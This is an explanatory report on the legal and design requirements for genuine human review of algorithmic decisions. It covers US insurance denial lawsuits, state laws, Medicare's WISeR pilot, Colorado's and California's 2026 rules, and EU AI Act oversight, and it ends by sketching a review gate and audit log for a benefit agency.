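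The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore ask whether people really made them. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce records on its internal AI Review Board and on how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors, but not the tool's source code or data. The plaintiffs probably lose little by not getting these, because pay and discipline records are likely to reveal more than source code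 about pressure on reviewers.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The cause could have been a tool that displaced doctors or a deliberate decision to apply stricter criteria. Denial rates also vary widely between insurers. A study by the health department's inspector general, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026), found that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied between 0.4% and 23% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain a range that wide, though the rates don't show which insurers were making the mistakes.

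No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations and notes that the court hasn't certified a class. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over PxDx.

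### State laws on who may deny care

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It covers AI, algorithms and other software that health insurers use to judge medical necessity, so it applies even to a system that only matches codes. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also can't base its result solely on data about groups of patients, which seems to apply to tools like nH Predict.

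If ProPublica's account is right, PxDx denials would break SB 1120 because the doctors did not consider patients' medical histories. The denials may well have broken older rules too. California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly, and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to see how a review lasting seconds could comply. SB 1120 makes the duty more explicit but sets no minimum review time, so a regulator who suspects rubber-stamping still has to find evidence in the insurer's records.

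Other states have since passed similar laws. In 2025, Texas barred the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". The word "partly" might cover a recommendation that a doctor merely countersigns, though it will be hard to distinguish assisting with a decision from partly making it. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland and Nebraska have also restricted automated denials.

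These state insurance laws generally don't govern employers' self-funded health plans or coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance for Medicare Advantage in February 2024. Under it, insurers may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end someone's care based on the prediction alone.

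### Medicare's own AI pilot

CMS has brought AI review into traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorization. Its pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Yaver (2026) explains in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that private contractors use AI to assess whether a request is clinically appropriate and meets Medicare's coverage rules.

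A human clinician must review every denial. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the contractors' pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, so they can earn more by denying more. CMS tries to counter this by withholding the contractor's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

That safeguard depends on denials being successfully appealed. In 2022, the latest year for which KFF gives comparable figures, people appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded, so about 1.8% of denials were overturned on appeal. At the same rates, a WISeR contractor would lose its payment on fewer than 2 denials in 100. The 2022 figures concern other services, so the real share could be quite different, but appeals would have to become far more common before they put much pressure on a contractor.

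The early results mostly concern delays and volume. By June, doctors and patients were calling the pilot "horrendous", according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). That month, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS for more data, as *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already sued CMS for records, and in September it published about 1,000 pages of them. They document widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Letters released in October show that CMS had challenged four of the six contractors within the first three months over problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable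 patterns of denials.

*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites 5,944 denials and one wait of 83 days from the released records. The wait is plainly a failure for that patient. The number of denials is harder to judge, because 5,944 would be many out of 10,000 requests but few out of 100,000. Even the denial rate wouldn't show how many patients should have had the treatment.

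*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the first study of the pilot's effects, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states compared with other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The counts include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

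This is good evidence that WISeR reduced use of the targeted services, as CMS wanted, but not that the denials were correct. Use would fall whether contractors refused useless injections, contractors refused needed ones, or doctors stopped asking because of the paperwork. To distinguish these causes, CMS would need independent clinicians to examine a random sample of the denied requests, along with some patients whose doctors never submitted one.

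## Colorado's 2026 rules: proving that a review was real

Colorado's new rules on automated decisions apply to hiring, lending, housing and education as well as insurance. If the person making a decision sees an AI score, the rules presume that the score influenced the result. A company that disagrees needs evidence of what else that person examined, how much time they had and whether they were free to reject the score. California's SB 1120, by contrast, requires a doctor's judgment before an insurer denies care but doesn't specify how the insurer would prove that the doctor exercised any.

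### From the 2024 act to SB 26-189

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in 2024. It required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). The law never took effect. After two years of lobbying and a lawsuit, Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026.

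Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* lists the duty of care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the requirements the new act leaves out. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) says that documentation, notices, record-keeping, a right to correct data and a right to human review in certain cases remain. Companies must now account for individual decisions rather than examine how a system treats people in general, as the 2024 law would have required. Their records may therefore show that someone considered an applicant properly without showing how often the system is wrong.

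The definitions in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) cover any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The act exempts ordinary spreadsheets, as well as tools that only summarise or organise information for someone to read. Cigna's argument that PxDx merely matches codes would do little to exempt it, because the act counts a classification as an output and names the handling of insurance claims. Uber would have a better chance of falling outside the act, which covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship and exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology.

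Most of a company's duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An outsider can't easily prove this, because only the company knows how its staff use the output.

### A score on the manager's screen

The act required Attorney General Phil Weiser to write detailed rules, and his office adopted them on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviews that output before or during the decision.

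Rule 6.3 illustrates the presumption with a hiring example. A manager reads each candidate's work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the company could probably rebut it with evidence of the review. In a variant, the manager picks whoever ranks first and examines nothing else, so the company cannot rebut the presumption.

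Both managers might hire the same person if the top-ranked candidate also gave the best interview. The hire alone wouldn't show which manager had done any work. The careful manager therefore needs a record of the interviews and samples, and writing "I made the final decision" in the file isn't enough.

The rules describe the evidence that can rebut the presumption. It should show that the decision maker carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). A manager who reads only the software's explanation of its own score would struggle to meet this condition, because the explanation comes from the same system. Peter Lund's caseworker would meet it by checking Lund's bank statement.

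The decision maker also needs "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. The rules set no minimum time, which is sensible, since rejecting a driver without a licence takes less time than comparing two experienced engineers. Cigna's medical director, with at most 9.5 seconds per claim, would not meet this requirement under any interpretation. The caseworker with ninety files is harder to judge, because in a day of seven and a half hours she has five minutes for each, which might be enough for a simple claim but far too little for a disputed one.

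The decision maker must have had both the authority to conduct their own review and knowledge of the subject, which are separate conditions. An experienced engineer has the expertise but not the authority if her employer expects her to hire whoever scores highest. A new recruiter with full power to reject the ranking may be unable to tell whether a work sample is good.

A company can also offer evidence that it made a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output". If a manager hired the fourth-ranked candidate, for example, the ranking clearly didn't determine the choice. This evidence is weaker as a defense of other decisions, since a manager who overrode the ranking once may have followed it blindly at other times.

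### What a successful rebuttal changes

If the company rebuts the presumption, the tool falls outside the act for that decision. The company then doesn't have to explain the tool's part in the rejection to the applicant or offer a second review. The company could still have discriminated, and other laws would still apply.

This gives companies a good reason to review applications properly at the start, but applicants can't check whether they did. The company first judges its own evidence and decides whether to send the explanation, which is due within 30 days of the decision on the application. If it doesn't send one and the Attorney General later finds the evidence too weak, the company will have missed the deadline. Cautious employers will probably send the explanation to everyone they reject.

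An employer could also avoid the presumption by hiding the scores until the manager has made a decision. That would be an improvement if the manager really decided without them. It wouldn't work for software that removes the bottom half of the applicants before the manager sees anyone. The act's definition of material influence includes ranking and "constraining", so the act can apply even if nobody at the company has seen a score. The manager's long interviews with the remaining candidates also wouldn't be evidence that anyone had considered the people the software removed.

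### The second review

An applicant who loses out in a decision covered by the act can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The company chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. Under the act's definition, the reviewer is trained for the task, considers the available relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the output.

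Much of that information has to come from the software's developer. The act requires developers to give their customers a statement of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. Trade secrets are protected, so a reviewer may know that length of employment lowered a score without knowing by how much.

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the August draft of the rules called for an independent reviewer other than the original decision maker where feasible. Companies have good reason to arrange this anyway, because a manager asked to reconsider her own decision has to admit a mistake to change it.

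According to Staney, the adopted rules also state that AI "may not assist" in this second review. The ban seems to cover not only scoring but also asking a chatbot to summarise a long application, even though the act exempts summarising tools from its definition of ADMT. However, the reviewer may still see the original score, so the second review is not necessarily independent of the first.

The adopted rules, as Staney reports them, set these deadlines:

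| What happens | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It makes an adverse decision that the tool influenced | Explain the decision and the tool's role | 30 days |
| The applicant asks for more information | Answer the request | 15 days |
| The applicant asks for human review | Confirm the request | 10 days |
| The applicant asks for human review | Finish the review | 45 days |

If a company rejects a job applicant on 4 January 2027, it has until 3 February to send its explanation. If she asks for more information on 5 February, the company must answer by 20 February. If she then requests a review on 22 February, and the 45 days run from her request, the company has until 8 April to finish it. That is 94 days after the rejection, and someone else has probably been doing the job for weeks by then.

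Colorado's second review is therefore an appeal, with the same weaknesses as Lund's. The act lets a rejection take effect before a person has looked at it. The presumption encourages earlier review, but a company can instead let its software reject people, then send the explanations on time and handle any requests for review.

The company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. Ogletree Deakins reports that the August draft proposed a test with several factors, and the adopted rules also include guidance on the phrase. Whether a review is reasonable depends heavily on how many people ask for one. Suppose a lender turns down 10,000 applicants a year and each review takes 45 minutes. If 1% ask, reviews take 75 hours a year. If 11.5% ask, the share of denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, reviews take about 860 hours, or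 nearly half of one employee's working year. That seems manageable for a lender of this size. A small landlord with one employee and a purchased screening tool might have a better argument that review is not commercially reasonable, particularly if that employee also made the first decision.

### What the reviewer's record must hold

Companies must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after the decision, or longer if another law requires it. The act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes. These identify the software that produced a score but do not show what a reviewer did with that score.

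The rebuttal evidence and the act's definition of meaningful human review imply a fuller list. For the original decision, the record should hold:

- the person affected, the decision and its date
- the AI output as the decision maker saw it, with the tool's name and version and the time it appeared
- the decision maker's name, relevant expertise and authority to reject the output
- the other evidence they examined, such as a work sample or interview notes
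- when they opened that evidence, when they decided, and how many other cases they had to handle that day
- whether the decision matched the output, and the reasons for it, with reference to the evidence

If the person asks for a second review, the company should add:

- the dates of the request, the confirmation and the result
- the second reviewer's name, training and authority, and whether they had any part in the first decision
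- the primary evidence they considered, including anything new that the applicant sent
- the information they had about the tool's purpose, inputs, limitations and main factors
- confirmation that no AI assisted them
- the outcome and the reasons for it

A note saying "reviewed, agree" would supply almost none of this. A useful note might record that the manager interviewed the candidate for 40 minutes on 12 January, found two missed delivery windows in her route-planning test, and only then saw her score of 58. An investigator could compare that note with the calendar and the test paper. Written reasons are easier to fake, especially now that a chatbot can write a plausible paragraph for every rejection, so the record should cite documents that exist independently of it.

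Few employers keep anything like this. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision about a candidate. Firms measured how quickly recruiters worked, and many bought AI tools to speed them up. An employer that now wants to rebut the presumption may have to let its recruiters work more slowly.

### How the rules changed and who objected

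The rules went through three versions in about three months. The first, from 11 August, offered two tests for material influence and asked the public to help choose between them, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains. One test was a presumption that companies could rebut with evidence. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) noted that either test could require companies to keep evidence of independent judgment, so the choice affected record-keeping less than it affected the number of tools covered.

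An interim draft followed on 6 October, and the presumption remained in the adopted text. The rule numbers changed, which can confuse readers of older commentary. In the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, Rule 6 covers the explanations that companies send after an adverse decision. In the adopted version, Rule 6 contains the presumption, and the deadlines for explanations and reviews are in Rules 7 and 8.

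Business groups objected to the presumption and to the timetable. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the position of the US Chamber of Commerce, which acknowledged some constructive revisions but wanted the presumption narrowed to match the act. The Chamber has a point about the wording, because the act requires an output to be a real factor and to affect the outcome, while the rule presumes both once somebody at the company has looked at a score. But the company can rebut the presumption, and it holds nearly all the evidence. The rejected drivers in Amsterdam could not have shown what Uber's risk team did, and a rejected job applicant in Denver is in the same position.

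The complaint about time is stronger. The Colorado Attorney General's office had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The interim draft is dated almost two weeks later, and the office adopted the final version six weeks before the rules were due to take effect. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents lenders, warned in September that its members might have two months or less to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and document their work. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups repeated the point at a hearing on 26 October and complained of conflicts with existing laws.

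The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. It also complained that the Attorney General's office had published no figures on compliance costs. This criticism is fair, but the Chamber's argument would also be easier to assess with an estimate of its own members' costs.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly filed comments urging stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. A separate comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it, so an invitation to appeal isn't enough. She asks for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers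 considered.

Thornhill's request would fix a weakness in the second review. An applicant who learns only that a company used her employment history can't tell whether the software misread a date. If she learns that the software counted her as unemployed for 2024, she can send a payslip. The August draft partly met this request by asking companies to give specific reasons, disclose any score behind the decision and describe the role of human reviewers. A company that tells an applicant "an employee reviewed your score" would need the review record to support that claim.

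### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

In early December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and rejected applicants get no new right to sue. National Law Review describes a conditional 60-day period in which companies can fix violations. A company can use that time to send a late explanation or reconsider an application, but it can't honestly create a record of a review that nobody documented or that never happened.

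Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber replied that the statement doesn't bind the office later and leaves "egregious" and "intentional" undefined. It asked the office to write the policy into the rules.

A federal court order is a bigger obstacle to enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

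xAI does not have to make that request yet. As the law firm Proskauer explains, the company has 28 days from the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law or any law that replaces it. The deadline is 17 December if the 28 days began on 19 November, and later if the rules have to become final first. The court will then need time to decide.

The order also protects companies from investigation and penalties for alleged violations up to the end of the 14 days, according to Bloomberg Government. If that protection carries over to the new act, an employer that picks the top name from a ranked list in January 2027 may never be investigated or penalized for it, even if Colorado wins. According to another analysis in the National Law Review, SB 26-189 has made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duties on discrimination that the company attacked. That would improve Colorado's chances in court,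 but it doesn't lift the order.

### California's rules

California's privacy regulator has its own rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, while Colorado's act has no size limit and includes nonprofits.

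The larger difference is how much a person must do before the rules stop applying. California's rules cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. The test resembles the one in the EU guidelines on Article 22, though it is more specific about what the person should know. It doesn't separately require that the person have enough time, but the requirement to analyse the output rules out a two-second review.

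The two managers in Colorado's example would fare differently in the two states:

| | Colorado | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reads samples, interviews candidates and sees scores | Presumed covered, but can probably rebut with evidence | Outside the rules, if the manager understands the score and has authority |
| Takes the top name without looking further | Covered | Covered, if the business is large enough |

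A careful manager in Colorado therefore needs evidence to escape the act, whereas California's rules don't apply in the first place if the manager does the same work. A Californian business would still be wise to keep records in case the regulator asks how it knows its managers did the work.

Where California's rules do apply, people get more choice. A business must generally let them opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. This requirement doesn't cover tools that only assess someone's ability to do a job and that work for this purpose without unlawful discrimination, so many rejected job applicants may get neither option. The business must also tell people in advance what part a human plays in the decision.

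A separate Californian law, SB 947, signed in September 2026, requires a person to corroborate an AI system's output before an employer uses it to discipline or dismiss a worker. The review therefore has to come before the harm, whereas Colorado's second review can come after it. The reviewer also has to use information other than the output.

The hard part is deciding what needs corroborating. Suppose software flags a delivery driver for padding his hours because his van stopped for 50 minutes. A supervisor checks the van's location record, which confirms the stop, and fires him. She has corroborated the stop but not that he padded his hours, since he may have been waiting for a customer to unload. To test the accusation, she would also have to look for evidence against it, starting with the delivery receipt and the driver's account.

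## The EU AI Act: building the review step and its log into the system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets requirements for the design of AI software and for the organisations that use it. Most of these apply to "high-risk" systems. The uses listed in Annex III include credit scoring, allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour, and assessing who is eligible for public benefits. If Peter Lund's agency were in the EU, its AI system would be high-risk.

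The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In Lund's case, the provider might be a software company and the deployer is the benefit agency.

### What the act asks for

Article 14, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

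Awareness is a modest goal, since a caseworker can know about the bias and still accept every recommendation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also criticises the act for dividing responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. The software company has to make awareness possible, but the agency sets the caseload that leaves caseworkers no time to act on it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve an output before it takes effect, so a supervisor with a stop button may be enough. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration,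 border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the match. For other systems, the act gives only general purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the act doesn't specify which data to record. A benefit system could therefore log every prediction without recording anything about the caseworker.

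Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short, given that Nick van Terheyden's dispute over a $350 blood test lasted seven months and Colorado requires companies to keep their records for three years.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell people like Lund that they are subject to it. "Support" presumably includes enough time, though the article doesn't mention time. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. Article 26 does describe the person's qualifications, but it leaves the choice to the deployer.

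Checking compliance will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional testing methods can't easily address requirements like these. A tester can quickly confirm that an override button works, but has to study caseworkers at work to learn whether they would press it in Lund's case.

### The new timetable

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

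| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive. This argument is reasonable for Article 14 in particular, because the article uses words like "effectively" and "proportionate" that a software company can't easily translate into a design without a standard.

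The strongest objections concern systems already on the market. The act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after the new date. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same model unchanged without meeting the requirements. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who calls this "a loophole" and expects companies to rush risky products to market. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might remain exempt indefinitely.

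The exemption existed before the delay, but the delay lets more systems qualify for it. Late standards are a good reason for giving a hiring tool another sixteen months, but not for still exempting it in 2035. The exemption may also discourage better review, because adding a proper review gate to an old product might count as the significant change that brings it under the act.

Lund's agency could rely on the exemption only until 2 August 2030. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by then, however old the system is. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, as does the AI Act's duty to support staff in learning about AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, explains that the 2026 regulation softened this duty. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge and now have to take measures to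 support it.

### A gate for Lund's claim

The act leaves the design to providers and deployers. In the benefit agency, a recommended refusal could pass through these states:

| State | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model recommends refusing Lund's claim | The software adds the claim to the review queue |
| Waiting | No letter can go out | A caseworker opens the file |
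| Under review | One named caseworker has the file | She accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, or refers it to a senior colleague |
| Decided | The review log holds her decision | The decision service checks the log |
| Released | The letter goes out | Lund can appeal |
| Expired | New evidence arrived before release | The model runs again and the claim returns to "proposed" |

The decision service is the part of the software that sends letters and starts or stops payments. Its main rule is to block any output that lacks a valid review record. The rule belongs in this service rather than on the caseworker's screen, because if the screen only hides the "send" button until she has decided, the nightly print job can still send the letters without her decision.

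A valid record has to match the output that the caseworker reviewed. Suppose she approves a refusal on Monday, and on Tuesday the claimant sends a corrected bank statement and the model produces a second refusal. Her approval shouldn't release the new one. The software can enforce this by storing her decision with a hash of the output, which is a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Before sending a letter, the decision service recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. It also checks that the reviewer had authority over this kind of claim and that she chose an option that permits release.

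*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and AI systems share. CHAP has two working implementations, but it is a draft that Shahid et al. don't yet consider a stable standard. It requires software to save a change of state and the matching log entry together or save neither. This rule suits the benefit agency well because a claim can't move to "decided" without leaving a record.

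The gate also depends on each account's permissions. The model's account should be able to read claims and propose outputs, but not record reviews or send letters. If it shares a login with the caseworkers, the software can approve its own recommendations. A reviewer can decide the claims assigned to her but can't edit past entries. An administrator can add users and repair the system but can't decide claims. Administrators are the hardest to constrain because they can usually change the gate's rules, so each rule change should need a second person's approval and appear in the log.

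If the review service goes down, the decision service finds no valid records and sends no refusals, which engineers call failing closed. Any existing payments to Lund continue, and his claim waits. He could lose his flat while he waits, so the agency also needs an emergency route, and the safest kind can only help the claimant. For instance, a named senior officer could authorise two weeks' provisional payment and give a reason. A caseworker would then review the claim once the system was back. The route shouldn't release AI refusals, because few refusals are urgent.

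Managers should count how often staff use the emergency route. Three uses a month may be emergencies, but if there are three hundred, staff are probably using the route to avoid a queue that is too long.

### What goes in the log

The log for Lund's claim might look like this:

| Field | Lund's entry | What it helps someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Input version | Bank statement received 1 July; income rules, version 12 | Whether the model had the right evidence |
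| Model version | Income model 4.3 | Whether errors began with an update |
| Output | Refuse; June earnings of $1,900; confidence 0.93 | What the caseworker was asked to judge |
| Evidence opened | Income calculation at 9.36; bank statement at 9.38 | Whether she went beyond the recommendation |
| Times | Queued 17.20 on 2 July; opened 9.35 and decided 9.42 on 3 July | Waiting time and review time |
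| Decision | Rejected; claim approved | Whether the result changed |
| Reason code | Deposit wrongly counted as earnings | How common this error is |
| Reason in words | The June deposit was a loan repayment | Whether the code fits the case |
| Reviewer | Name, role, and 34 other files that day | Authority and workload |

The reason code makes it possible to count how often each reason occurs, and the written reason helps readers understand the individual decision. The menu of codes shouldn't have a default option, since hurried staff will leave it selected.

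The log should be append-only, so people can add entries but can't change or delete them. If the caseworker clicks the wrong reason code, she adds a correction and the original stays. CHAP can also link the entries by storing each entry's hash in the next one. If a manager changes entry 4,001 from "accepted" to "rejected" after a complaint, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4,002, and an auditor can detect the change.

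Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash and hide the alteration. To prevent this, the agency could send the latest hash to an outside auditor each night. Even then, an entry can be false from the start. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP can't stop a person from approving something without reading it.

A log that nobody can delete also conflicts with privacy. Lund's bank statement shows far more about him than his income. The agency can keep the statement in its ordinary records, with a deletion date, and put only a reference and a hash in the log. Once the agency deletes the statement, nobody can check whether the caseworker read it correctly, so the deletion date should allow time for appeals and audits.

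### Rewording a refusal and reversing it

Caseworkers will also edit outputs without disagreeing with them. Suppose the system's draft letter tells a claimant "you failed to declare earnings", and the caseworker changes this to "our records show earnings of $1,900". This softens the letter, but the claimant still gets no money. In Lund's case, the caseworker replaces the refusal with an approval. If the log records only "edited" for both, it doesn't show which edit changed the decision.

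CHAP has an optional field, "intent_preserved", which is true if the person expressed the same decision in other words and false if they substituted a different one. Many rewordings suggest that the system communicates badly. If people often substitute a different decision, that suggests the system decides badly.

The distinction can change the override rate considerably. If caseworkers edit 120 of 1,000 refusals, but 100 of the edits affect only the wording, they have changed 12% of the outputs and 2% of the decisions. Anyone estimating decision accuracy needs the 2% figure.

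CHAP doesn't dictate how people use the field, and a busy reviewer may tick the wrong box. For benefit claims, the software can compare the result and the amount before and after the edit and fill in the field automatically. This comparison would still miss some important changes. For example, a caseworker might uphold a refusal but correct the reason for it, which doesn't change the payment but could decide the appeal. The agency should record changes to the stated grounds separately.

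### 50,000 decisions a day

A gate needs enough people behind it. Suppose a national benefit agency makes 50,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes three minutes:

50,000 × 3 minutes = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours

If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews, the agency needs about 417 of them, before allowing for holidays and sickness. With 100 reviewers, it has 600 hours of review time a day. They can review 12,000 decisions properly and leave 38,000 in the queue, or give all 50,000 an average of 43 seconds each. The gate will produce either a backlog or rubber-stamping, and probably both.

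The agency can instead send only some outputs to a reviewer, for example by choosing those with the most serious consequences. Suppose 4,000 of the 50,000 decisions refuse, reduce or stop a payment. Reviewing all of them at eight minutes each takes 533 hours. The remaining 67 hours allow three-minute checks on about 1,330 of the 46,000 approvals, or 2.9%. If the agency picks those approvals at random, it can also estimate how many ineligible people the system pays, which it can't do from a log of refusals alone.

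An agency could misjudge which consequences are serious. It might class a $40 reduction as minor, but losing that money could make Lund miss his rent. A mistaken approval can also hurt a claimant, who may have to pay the money back a year later. The agency should therefore base the categories on what happens to claimants, and check them against the complaints it receives.

The other common method routes outputs by the model's confidence, its numerical estimate of how likely it is to be right. An example policy in CHAP sends outputs with confidence below 0.70 to full review and those from 0.70 up to 0.85 to a spot check. Outputs above that range skip review or go into a sample. High-consequence tasks get full review regardless of confidence.

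Sending reviewers only the refusals the model is unsure about can save a lot of work if its confidence scores are informative. Suppose the model is confident about 800 of 1,000 proposed refusals, of which 40 are wrong, and unsure about the other 200, of which 60 are wrong. Reviewers who see only those 200 will be looking at files with a 30% error rate. But even if they catch every error, 40 of the 100 wrong refusals will be issued without review.

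Lund's refusal could easily be among the 40. The model gave it a confidence score of 0.93, and would probably give an equally high score to a refusal of the next claimant whose sister repaid a loan. CHAP doesn't guarantee what a given confidence score means and leaves the testing to operators. In the EU, a refusal issued without review would generally also be a solely automated decision under Article 22. An agency can use confidence scores to decide which refusals get a longer review, but it shouldn't use them to exempt any refusal from review.

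### Agents that keep asking for approval

The system described so far produces one recommendation per claim. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software, and may ask for permission at each step. For Lund's claim, it might request his bank records, email his employer, recalculate his income, update his file and draft the letter.

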